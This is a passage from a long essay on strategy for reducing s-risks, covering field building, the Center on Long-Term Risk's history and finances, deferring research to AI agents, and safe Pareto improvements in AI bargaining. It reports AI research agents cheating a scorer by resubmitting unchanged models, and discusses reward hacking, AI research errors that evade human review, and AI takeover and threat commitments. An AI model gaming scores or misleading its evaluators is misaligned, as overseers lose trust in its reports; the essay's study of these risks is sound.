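Others might have made some of these discoveries anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other groups have followed up on the original result, and Britain's AI Security Institute lists the inoculation paper among its research. People worried about s-risks may add more by studying sadism or spite than reward hacking, which companies have commercial reasons to prevent. If future AI systems are very different from today's, much of the technical detail will lose its value, but researchers no longer gain much by waiting to study current systems.

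### How premature direct work does harm

Direct work that begins too early can cause harm as well as waste time. In a line of research called strategic readiness, the Center on Long-Term Risk examines how its own proposals might backfire and which developments would show that they are safe to implement.

Baumann warns that overly controversial advocacy could provoke a serious and possibly permanent backlash, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements could itself lead to s-risks. Paul Christiano has argued that spreading values is often zero-sum, because other groups respond by spreading opposing ones. Baumann replied in 2017 that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, and that concern for animals had not produced a movement against it. Suleyman's warning about AI welfare suggests that digital minds may be a more divisive cause. Advocacy can also make advocates themselves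 more extreme. *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, by Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues, examines the role of self-persuasion, in which people influence their own views by arguing for them.

An early sign of backlash is that people who had only disagreed start campaigning for the opposite. If a political party that had never mentioned digital minds promised to deny them legal protection forever, campaigners would have good reason to reconsider their approach.

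A measure against one risk can also increase another. DiGiovanni gives the example of a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI system human values. A system whose only goal is to make paper clips would not specifically aim to cause suffering. But if developers teach a system to reduce suffering and make one mistake, it might try to increase suffering instead. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this problem, when a bug made a language model maximise the poorly rated outputs that researchers had meant to minimise. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could make a near miss worse, because their AI systems might then harm those beings too.

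Designers can look for this danger by asking what would happen if the most important part of a measure worked in reverse. If the result would be vast suffering, the measure needs much stronger safeguards before anyone uses it. Objections from people who work on other risks are another early sign of danger. Knutsson suggests a general rule that measures to prevent extinction should also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. This would rule out some dangerous plans, but for many large measures nobody can yet tell whether they meet it.

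Early work can also fix a field's attention on the wrong scenario. Ord's imagined researcher wastes only her own decade, but if she trained students, won grants and built an organisation around her forecast, many other people would have a reason to keep believing it. A research plan that stays the same as new evidence arrives is a warning sign. The Center on Long-Term Risk has so far avoided this in its experimental work. It began by concentrating on suffering caused by conflict between AI systems, but now also studies AI systems that might want to cause suffering for other reasons. A group whose priorities had not changed during the past ten years of AI progress would need to explain why.

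## Founding a research field and community

Any measure against an s-risk needs people who can design it and persuade others to adopt it, and they may have to start training long before anyone knows what the measure will be. Field building supplies these people in advance and creates a lasting body of researchers, research questions, institutions and funders.

### Why start before the problem is urgent

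Suppose a government wants to write the first binding rules for digital minds in 2040 and needs advice from someone who understands both law and theories of suffering. A student who began a doctorate in 2028 could have worked on the question for several years by then, while one who began in 2038, when everybody could see the problem was urgent, would still be writing a thesis. More funding in 2038 would attract more students, but it couldn't produce experienced advisers by 2040.

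Trust takes just as long to earn. Szilárd had a secrecy plan ready in 1939 but lacked the standing to persuade the French, and nobody could have given it to him in the few weeks when it mattered. Officials are more likely to listen to people who have published careful work for twenty years and admitted their mistakes.

A field can also pass on motivation. Preserving papers about s-risks helps only if somebody later wants to read them. Students who learn from people who care about the subject may come to care about it themselves, and later teach others. If the main danger is that later actors will understand s-risks and do nothing, passing on motivation matters more than preserving the papers.

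Baumann sees a strong case for making what he calls capacity building a main priority, because we know so little about what the future will look like. Capacity building means putting compassionate people of the future in a better position to reduce suffering. This requires a community that is interested in the problem and knowledgeable about it, but he thinks simply trying to convince as many people as possible would be a mistake. The community also has to remain stable for a long time, make useful outside contacts, improve its ideas and keep healthy social norms, all of which a fast-growing group can easily neglect.

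### How much a head start is worth

Early members can recruit later ones, so a small head start may grow into a large one, as Ord's point about growth suggests. Suppose ten researchers found a group in 2026, and each year it recruits one newcomer for every five members. If nobody leaves, it would have 383 members in 2046. If the founders waited until 2031, it would have 154 by then, 229 fewer.

Real groups lose people, though. Some members leave for better-paid jobs or burn out, and others stay in research but come to care more about something else (value drift). The number of people who would ever want to join may also be limited. The table shows how much each of these factors changes the result.

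| Assumption | Members in 2046 if the group starts in 2026 | Members in 2046 if it starts in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment only | 383 | 154 |
| 10% of members also leave each year | 47 | 32 |
| Another 5% of those remaining drift to other aims each year | 17 | 15 |
| Recruitment only, but no more than 100 people would ever join | 100 | 100 |

With both departures and value drift, the head start adds only two people. With saturation it adds nobody by 2046, although the group that started first will have done about 500 more person-years of work. The example also suggests that founders should put effort into keeping people, which can matter as much as finding them. If the 2026 group in the second row halved its departure rate to 5%, it would have 137 members in 2046 instead of 47.

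The rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for people who work on s-risks. Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, gives reasons to expect heavy losses. Most past social movements no longer exist, some because they won and many because people lost interest. He also cites research led by Harvard psychologists, which found that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change over the next decade. This makes a recruit's sincere promise to stay less reliable than it sounds.

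Tomasik illustrates saturation with a quantity that almost doubles each period at first and then levels off at 50. Over 23 periods the total is 884. Starting one period earlier raises the total by only 5.5%, to 933, although someone who saw only the first few periods would have expected it to nearly double.

He makes an exception for AGI that locks in values, because a movement's support at that moment is what matters. If the decisive year in the example were 2038 instead of 2046, the group that started in 2026 would have 89 members and the later one 36, even with the limit of 100. A head start matters most when the decisive year comes while the group is still growing quickly.

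### The haste consideration

In *The haste consideration*, a post for 80,000 Hours, Wage (2012) uses a similar idea to argue that altruists should hurry. He compares two lives. In the first, you do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life improving the world. In the second, you spend the two years recruiting one person who is at least as good at improving the world as you are, then never do anything altruistic again. The second life does at least as much good, because your recruit does at least as much as you would have done. Wage infers that your next two years may matter more than all your later ones.

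The comparison assumes, as Wage mentions in passing, that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. But the people who are easiest to persuade are often those who were about to join anyway. If your recruit works on s-risks for thirty years but would have found the field on her own three years later, you have added only three years of work. If she gave up useful research on AI safety to join you, you also have to subtract the value of that research.

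Tomasik tests the argument on the past. If a movement was growing by 50% a year in 1975, and doing work a year earlier made it 50% more valuable, then one person's work in 1975 was worth that of almost 192,000 people in 2005. He finds this hard to believe of anyone except perhaps a founder. He suspects that even the modern animal rights movement would have emerged without the philosopher Peter Singer, though slightly smaller or a few years later.

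*How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's post, reports that hardly anybody in effective altruism still seemed to accept the argument. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible, and many people who work on s-risks have links to it. The movement's growth had slowed from more than 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% between 2018 and 2020. The author had also found close friends much easier to recruit than anyone else, and now suggests that some students should spend about a month on recruitment and others about a year.

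The same post's author complains that recruits kept their original priorities when the movement's leaders changed theirs. One reader replied that recruitment can still be worthwhile. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work, and you later discover a cause ten times better than your original one. If only a quarter of that work moves to the new cause, those six months are worth five years on the old one. The author conceded that recruits' slowness to change priorities doesn't refute the case for haste, but still thought recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty, because people change their views so little after joining.

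Someone who joins the field to stop one kind of AI system from making threats may find it hard to leave that project when the evidence changes. This is a serious problem for a field that may be preparing for the wrong scenario. It seems safer to recruit people to work out which suffering risks are most serious, because they will expect the answer to change.

### From first questions to an established discipline

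Founders first have to define questions clearly enough for strangers to work on them. Even a small error here can put people off. Researchers' first definition of s-risks focused on the astronomical stakes of settling space, and could have covered a galaxy-wide utopia where people still had occasional headaches. This put some readers off because it seemed to imply that someone should prevent the whole utopia. Gloor and his colleagues then adopted the present definition, which was an easy change to make while the field was small.

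The next job is to produce results. In a comment that Tomasik quotes, Ord warns that a group won't grow for long if its members only recruit people to recruit more people. He suggests that an organisation spend perhaps half its time on the work itself. Good early results also attract people who have no prior commitment to the cause. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser describes how easy such results were to find in law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions. One professor recalled getting tenure for pointing out, in work on bankruptcy, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

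Training comes after the first research, because newcomers need supervisors who have done some themselves. The need for supervisors limits how fast a field can grow without lowering its standards. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its summer research fellowship but took only four people, partly so that each would have a good mentor.

Founders also need funding that will continue if a single donor loses interest. Nate Soares of MIRI once said he would very likely prefer $10 million immediately to $20 million in five years, partly because early money would give MIRI more influence over AI safety by the time the field had more funding. Tomasik finds this reasoning sensible but denies that all charitable money loses value this quickly, because new opportunities appear as old ones close.

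Some fields are easier to fund because their ideas benefit rich people. Muehlhauser thinks this may be the biggest reason neoliberalism succeeded. That movement for free markets and limited government grew from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 into the dominant economic outlook in Britain and America by 1980. Future digital minds can't pay anyone to protect them. However, the environmental and animal advocacy movements grew mostly through many small donors, and much of their work brings those donors no material benefit.

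Finally, a young field needs links to established disciplines, which can supply trained people and jobs. Law and economics owed much of its early success to Henry Manne, an academic who organised economics courses for law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended one. He also set up fellowships for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts. People worried about s-risks could copy this by teaching AI engineers about extortion, or by paying philosophers to study machine learning.

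### What the s-risk field has built

The Center on Long-Term Risk was founded in July 2013, according to its *Transparency* page, and volunteers did all the work at first. The center spent $28,422 in 2014. It was called the Foundational Research Institute for several years. It operated within the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and that charity's predecessors until the end of 2021, when its operations moved to an independent charity in London.

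Althaus and Gloor's 2016 text and the 2017 introductions by Baumann and Daniel gave the field a shared vocabulary. There was still no single comprehensive introduction to s-risks, so Baumann wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, which came out in 2022. It covers the main types of s-risks, the arguments for and against prioritizing them, the biases that affect how people think about them, and possible ways to prevent them.

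A second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, publishes many of Baumann's essays and gives more attention to values and politics. It overlaps with the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Baumann has been a trustee since December 2021 and Daniel is also a trustee. People who introduced the subject in 2017 are still involved, which is encouraging, but the overlap also means that a few people's judgements affect most of the field.

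The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page gives the charity's official income and spending since it became independent. Open Charities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*, which copies data from the official register, adds the number of employees. The last row below comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Budget*.

| Period | Income | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2013 | – | None | Volunteers only |
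| 2014 | – | $28,422 | – |
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | 15 |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | 13 |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | 17 |
| 2025 (planned) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million | – |

The figures for 2021–2022 cover almost eighteen months, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) explain, so spending rose faster in 2023 than the table suggests. The plan for 2025 excludes depreciation and grants from the Center's separate fund. If we also exclude depreciation from the middle estimate in the Center's *Budget* for 2024, planned core spending fell by 29%, from £2.11 million in 2024 to £1.50 million in 2025.

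The Center grew a great deal between 2014 and 2022 but has not kept growing since. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* reports a sudden funding shortfall that led the Center to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% and staff to take voluntary pay cuts. The Center still ended 2023 with a surplus of about £1 million, so the shortfall was temporary. It ran a small deficit in 2024.

It then changed leaders twice in one year. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025 and became a special adviser. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor replaced him, but Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke took charge of experimental research.

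Staff departures affected community building most. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), 23 people took part in a six-week introductory course early that year, and ten took part in the summer research fellowship. The 2023 numbers were 24 and ten. In 2025 there were only four summer fellows, so the Center was training fewer researchers just as its experiments were attracting more interest from others. It still completed the first run of a new foundations course that year and kept giving career advice.

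The Center hoped to raise $400,000 for 2026. It planned to hire up to three experimental researchers, one conceptual researcher and a coordinator to rebuild the community, focusing on members with contacts at AI companies. Its summer update shows that research on inoculation prompting continued. Hiring plans depend on money and candidates, so they are weak evidence of whether the field is growing again.

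### What the early start achieved

The early start gave the field its basic concepts, so people who take up the subject now don't have to begin by defining s-risks and sorting them by cause. The Center also still uses surrogate goals in its research on bargaining.

It also meant that a team was already in place when language models became good enough to study, although other groups might soon have discovered emergent misalignment without that team. Some of the training has also succeeded. Daniel Tan joined the staff after a summer fellowship and later helped to write the case for research on model personas. But one successful fellow doesn't show how well the programme works on average.

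The early start is harder to connect with any reduction in s-risks. Twelve years after its founding, the Center was still turning its ideas about bargaining into practical requests for AI companies. Those requests would have made little sense before companies could build systems that bargain, so the timing doesn't prove that the work failed. But it does mean that the work has mostly created an ability to act, whose value depends on whether anyone uses it in time.

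The field has links to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. In 2023 the Center's fund paid for an academic to teach less and spend more time on cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also helped pay for the Center's experiments on spite. These links show that s-risk researchers supported cooperative AI and benefited from it, but not that they founded it.

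### Bioethics and cryonics

American doctors were once the accepted authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised moral questions that, according to Muehlhauser, most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full time and called themselves bioethicists. Private foundations paid for much of their work. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

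When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready. They influenced laws and decisions that still matter, and they wrote the textbooks. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

Muehlhauser thinks early funders played a major part in the rise of bioethics for about $10–20 million. They did the obvious things, such as paying for research centres, workshops and visiting scholars, and were lucky that so much came of it. People still disagree about whether the rise of bioethics was good. It also depended on doctors leaving medical ethics open to outsiders. A history that Muehlhauser quotes says European medical societies kept control of medical ethics, so bioethicists there had much less influence.

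Money alone doesn't seem to explain why bioethics grew faster than the study of s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk spent about £6.1 million between July 2021 and the end of 2024, a fairly large sum for a young field even allowing for inflation since the 1970s. Bioethicists had patients, scandals and court cases to discuss, while s-risk researchers are still waiting for the events that would make officials ask for their help. Bioethicists also began only about a decade before the decisions they influenced, so their success is stronger evidence for starting ten years early than for starting fifty years early.

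Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its advocates appealed to the public before doing much scientific work, and they were dismissive of cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures. Cryobiologists resented the attention cryonics received. According to one cryonicist, they changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time Muehlhauser wrote, half a century after the practice began.

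Muehlhauser saw a similar pattern in molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom, whose advocates antagonised chemists. He is very unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because other scientists doubted that the technology would work. Still, s-risk researchers are in a similar position, because they make claims that sound strange and need help from AI researchers who may think the subject is science fiction. Attacking those researchers in popular books and interviews would be an easy way to get attention, but it would make the field harder to build.

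### Did the field attract the right people?

Lukas Gloor has criticised the field from the inside. He says that he and others began working on s-risks because such events would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, and only then looked for ways they might happen. Most researchers instead start with a problem they can see and ask how to fix it. Starting from the worst imaginable outcome makes it easier to exaggerate how likely a scenario is, because people are searching for reasons to believe in it. It also selects people for their moral views instead of their ability to solve the problem.

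Gloor thinks the most promising ways to reduce s-risks from AI often require understanding how powerful AI systems work and how developers train them. Most people in the s-risk field had not specialised in this. He suggests that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may be better placed to find solutions. They could at least watch for opportunities, even if it is too early to act on them. He doesn't think their usual work is enough, because it might reduce some s-risks but increase others.

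He made this criticism soon after the Center started working with language models, and its later experiments answer part of it. The criticism also applies less to people who want to widen moral concern or improve politics, since neither requires much technical skill. But it weakens the case for recruiting people early based only on shared values. A founder in 2013 could not have known that language models would matter so much, but could have looked for people with broad technical training who were willing to change topics.

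*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) discusses the related problem that outsiders associate s-risks with a narrow set of ethical views. Ajantaival compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets lead to vast suffering. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while preventing s-risks is like improving the average ticket. In this analogy, people who disagree about how much to prioritize preventing extinction can still agree that preventing s-risks is worthwhile.

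The proposal is to work on goals that other people already share and that probably reduce s-risks too. Doctors recommend exercise because it protects against many diseases, so patients don't need to know which disease they would otherwise have had. Similarly, people could promote cooperation over new technologies, or try to keep vengeful people out of power, without knowing which s-risk is most likely. Such goals may attract allies who would never join a group devoted to s-risks. They are also easier to measure, and they give members something positive to work toward, so fear isn't their only motivation.

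Sharing goals has drawbacks as well. If many people already want a goal, a few more may add little, as DiGiovanni says about reducing polarisation. A movement might also become so absorbed in a popular goal that it forgets why it chose that goal. For example, a group that promoted cooperation between AI companies might measure its success by the number of agreements they signed, even if none of the agreements protected digital minds. Ajantaival recognises that no substitute goal matches the real one perfectly and wants people to keep revising their choices, which requires some researchers to keep studying s-risks directly.

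### Signs that a young field is failing

Since a field may have to wait decades for the events it is preparing for, its members can't judge it by whether it has prevented an s-risk. They can look for earlier signs of trouble:

- Public attention grows much faster than the number of results that outside experts take seriously, as happened in cryonics.
- Recruits mostly become recruiters, and few of them ever do research or use it to influence a decision.
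- Experienced people leave faster than the field can train others to replace them. The Center's two changes of leadership in 2025 make this worth watching.
- One donor could end most of the work by losing interest. The Center has several institutional funders, but the shortfall in 2022 shows that this isn't complete protection.
- Outsiders can't check the work. The Center has not published much of its research on how its own proposals might backfire. Secrecy can be sensible when the subject is threats, but it makes mistakes harder to find.
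- Members can't criticise the field's priorities without losing their standing in it.

A field can recover if its members and funders notice such problems. In 1980 the conservative legal movement in America was losing to better-organised liberal lawyers. That year Michael Horowitz wrote a report for a foundation that supported the movement. He criticised the movement for depending on local businesses, which dropped its principles whenever those principles threatened profits, and for preferring easily measured activities to a long intellectual effort. Many of the movement's funders accepted the criticism. By the 1990s they had moved their money to organisations that followed his advice, and those organisations were much more successful.

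## Leaving the research to AI systems

A newer reason to defer is that people may need decades to build a research field, and AI systems might be able to do the research before the field is ready. Suppose that by 2035 a donor can hire AI researchers that work faster than any person and cost a few pounds an hour. In a week they might redo and improve on everything people had written about s-risks since 2026. In that case, the people who wrote it would have done more good by working on something else.

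### The case for waiting for AI

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect the AI contribution to research to keep growing at least 25-fold a year if current trends last until it matches the human contribution. They expect this because companies would have more computing power and each model would become cheaper to run.

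An organisation with 15 researchers would do 150 person-years of work in ten years. If it could instead run the AI equivalent of 15 researchers for one year and 25 times as many the next, it would complete the same amount of work less than five months into the second year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use drug discovery as an example of work that can wait. If AI soon speeds up the search for new drugs, the work people do today without it makes a difference only until then. Even so, a drug found two years early helps patients during those two years. Research on a distant s-risk helps nobody in the meantime, so the case for leaving it to AI is stronger, unless someone needs the answer before AI systems can supply it.

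For this kind of deferral to work, four things have to be true:

- Capable AI researchers arrive before the closing date of the s-risk.
- They are good at questions where nobody gets clear feedback on the answers.
- The people who make the decisions trust the answers when they are right, and can tell when they aren't.
- Somebody asks about s-risks in the first place.

If each condition had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. The 80% is invented, and human research has to meet similar conditions, since governments can ignore human researchers as easily as AI systems. But the calculation shows that someone can be confident about AI progress and still doubt that AI will take care of s-risks.

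### Which problems can wait

Some people think that only AI alignment needs work now. They argue that a misaligned superintelligent system will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve them. The first half of this argument fails for s-risks because a misaligned system might itself cause vast suffering. Even people who expect AI to take over therefore have reason to care what kind of system it is.

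MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly dispute the claim that preparation can wait for AI systems. For technologies that will probably arrive late, such as nanotechnology, they see limited value in doing more now than having a few people develop expertise. But some opportunities will disappear before superintelligence can help. They expect countries to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and faster research wouldn't necessarily shorten the negotiations.

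Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share. Similarly, two rivals might agree today never to threaten digital minds, because neither knows which would be better placed to make such threats. A superintelligent adviser could draft a better treaty later, but the stronger side might not want to sign it.

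A study of how wild animals might fare on other planets can probably wait until AI systems can do it, but a treaty on who may settle those planets might be needed sooner.

Early work can also affect whether anyone uses AI advice and how good that advice is. Civil servants who work on sensitive subjects in Britain and America can't easily use the most powerful models, and changing the rules takes time. A sycophantic system will agree with a minister who assumes that digital minds don't matter. Developers could instead train AI advisers to raise ethical considerations that the user hasn't mentioned, which would make it less important for users to ask the right question.

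### What AI researchers can already do

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on a type of research where success is easy to measure. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

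Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train a model for about 30 minutes and receive a score based on three to five tests. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more test secret to check whether the improvements were genuine.

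On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on the secret test. The methods the researchers selected for further checks still worked on larger models, in one case 4.7 times larger. On seven of the problems, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people earned $150 an hour.

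This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

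Agents like these could probably search for ways to make language models less spiteful or sadistic if they had good tests for those traits. Chen and colleagues list the lack of tests for some behaviours among the main obstacles to automating this research. Spite would need more than one test, because methods that agents developed against a single test did not generalise.

The agents also depended on what people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which built on an earlier paper. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier work, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%, although this was a single trial. Baumann's point that later generations will know more partly because of earlier research may also apply to AI systems, which have less to build on when a subject has few published papers.

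### Research without a score

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One of the questions was about the personas of language models, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also studies.

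The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped the most ambitious ones after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

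Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also plan to test newer models, so their findings may soon be out of date. For now, though, the findings are a reason to doubt that AI systems can take over the conceptual research on s-risks. An agent that had to work out which s-risks are most serious might consider three scenarios, reject two on thin evidence and write a carefully hedged paper about the third. It could not run an experiment to check whether it had rejected the wrong ones.

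AI systems may be useful as critics before they can do such research themselves. In their own reviews, the agents found many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked data. But the agents rejected every draft, so nobody can tell whether they would have recognised a good paper.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute worry more about AI research that is wrong but convincing than about obviously bad research, which does little harm. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people are systematically bad at judging. If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. This could happen even if the systems aren't trying to deceive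 anyone.

Combining many results can make the problem worse. Suppose ten AI-written papers all conclude that a certain kind of digital mind can't suffer, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of consciousness, and the 30% is the chance that the theory is false, the other nine papers add almost no evidence to the first. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be common, because copies of one AI system share their training.

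Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments led them to abandon the idea. Experiments might never expose a false belief about which minds can suffer, so people could act on it for centuries without seeing any sign of a mistake.

Human research on s-risks has the same weakness, because the field is small and its members share many assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people also make undetected errors, but predict that errors in AI research will be harder to find, partly because they may not resemble human mistakes. If they are right, someone who leaves conceptual questions entirely to AI systems may get a confident answer and have no good way to check it. Independent human work would be useful as a comparison even if it were slower and no more accurate on average.

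### Commitments made too early

The greatest danger in waiting for better AI researchers is that other AI systems may make binding commitments first. Suppose two AI systems want the same region's electricity. Before seeing what the other has done, each commits to taking two-thirds and to punishing any rival that resists. Together they have claimed more electricity than there is, so both must carry out their threats. A wiser successor might see that this was a terrible mistake but still have to carry out the threat, because a commitment makes a threat believable only if nobody can easily withdraw it.

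AI systems might become able to make such commitments before they can judge them well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and bad at recognising when to abandon an approach. A more powerful system with the same strengths and weaknesses could write and enforce a binding policy without foreseeing how its rivals would respond. Nobody knows how long AI systems would stay that way, but even a few months might be enough to do lasting damage.

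### How a safe Pareto improvement works

Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off, could make such conflicts less destructive. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Suppose AI systems A and B want the same resource. Each can stand firm or give way, and if both stand firm, they carry out their threats. The numbers show how good each result is for A, then for B.

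| What A and B choose | Without an agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A stands firm, B gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A gives way, B stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

An ordinary compromise could easily fail here. If A and B tossed a coin to decide who backs down, each would get 3 on average. But if each expects the other to back down, each expects 5 and will refuse the toss.

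The agreement in the table avoids this problem by using an option that B would never choose alone. B could hand over the whole resource, which would be worth 8 to A and nothing to B. Since A and B never get more than 6 between them otherwise, this creates something extra to share. The agreement then works in three steps:

1. A and B bind themselves to follow a fixed rule that turns their signals into actions.
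2. Each signals either "stand firm" or "give way", without yet doing anything.
3. They carry out whatever the rule requires. If A signals firmness and B signals giving way, B hands over the resource and A pays B 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both signal firmness, they hold a lottery with a five-in-twelve chance that they carry out their threats. Otherwise, both give way.

The agreement's milder penalty doesn't make standing firm more tempting for either system, because every payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Without the agreement, A gains 2 by standing firm if B gives way and loses 10 if B doesn't. With it, A gains 1 or loses 5. In both cases, standing firm is worthwhile only if the chance that B also stands firm is below one in six. A and B should therefore signal whatever they would otherwise have done, and neither needs to know what the other expects.

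The agreement depends on commitments that both sides can rely on, and on some way for one to pay the other. The two sides also have to agree on which improvement to use, because there may be several and they may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of several sizes. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements possible in many more of these games, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

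A further difficulty for s-risks is that the numbers measure only what A and B want. If their threats involve torturing digital minds, an agreement could satisfy both systems and still leave some of those minds to suffer. When both systems signal firmness in this example, they still carry out their threats five times in twelve. People who want to prevent suffering therefore need improvements that replace the harm with something harmless, as surrogate goals are meant to do.

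### Why prepare these agreements beforehand

A and B can make their agreement only if neither has already committed to standing firm. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people involved in their decisions, might make commitments that are incompatible with such agreements, or might weaken other parties' incentives to accept them. By the time AI systems had worked out the best form of agreement, it might no longer be available.

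However, AI systems may adopt safe Pareto improvements without help because it is in their interest. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied players that act through computer programs able to respond to each other's code. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers a program that can renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each can secure at least what it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. The players don't need to agree on a particular improvement in advance, but renegotiation doesn't guarantee them more than this minimum.

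If real AI systems resemble these players, human work on safe Pareto improvements will add little. This work matters most if some systems will commit before they have thought about renegotiating. Nobody has good evidence about how likely that is, but finding out would be a reasonable use of research time now.

AI companies may be able to reduce the danger without a complete theory of bargaining. They could forbid their systems from making irrevocable commitments to other AI systems until researchers have studied the consequences. This would also make it safer to leave the rest of the research to AI.

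Companies could also choose better rules for negotiation. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone who decides which of two games other people will play. Sometimes one game is sure to turn out better, even if nobody can predict how the players will behave in either. A company might be able to compare two sets of negotiation rules for its AI systems in this way.

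### Preparing the questions

Someone who expects AI to do most of the research can still prepare what it will need. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest developing well-scoped questions and collecting high-quality data so that AI systems can start useful work sooner. During very rapid progress, gaining a few months could mean finding an answer before the problem arises. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, AI agents find promising methods and people then refine those methods.

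The best preparation depends on how anyone could check the answers. For s-risks it might include the following:

| Question for AI researchers | How to check an answer | What people could prepare now |
|---|---|---|
| How can developers make a model less spiteful? | Tests that the AI researchers haven't seen | Several different tests for spite |
| Which agreements would make threats less harmful? | Proofs, plus a judgement about whether real systems fit the assumptions | Realistic cases of bargaining, including ones where known proposals fail |
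| Which s-risks are the most serious? | No direct check | Earlier arguments, with the considerations that overturned them |

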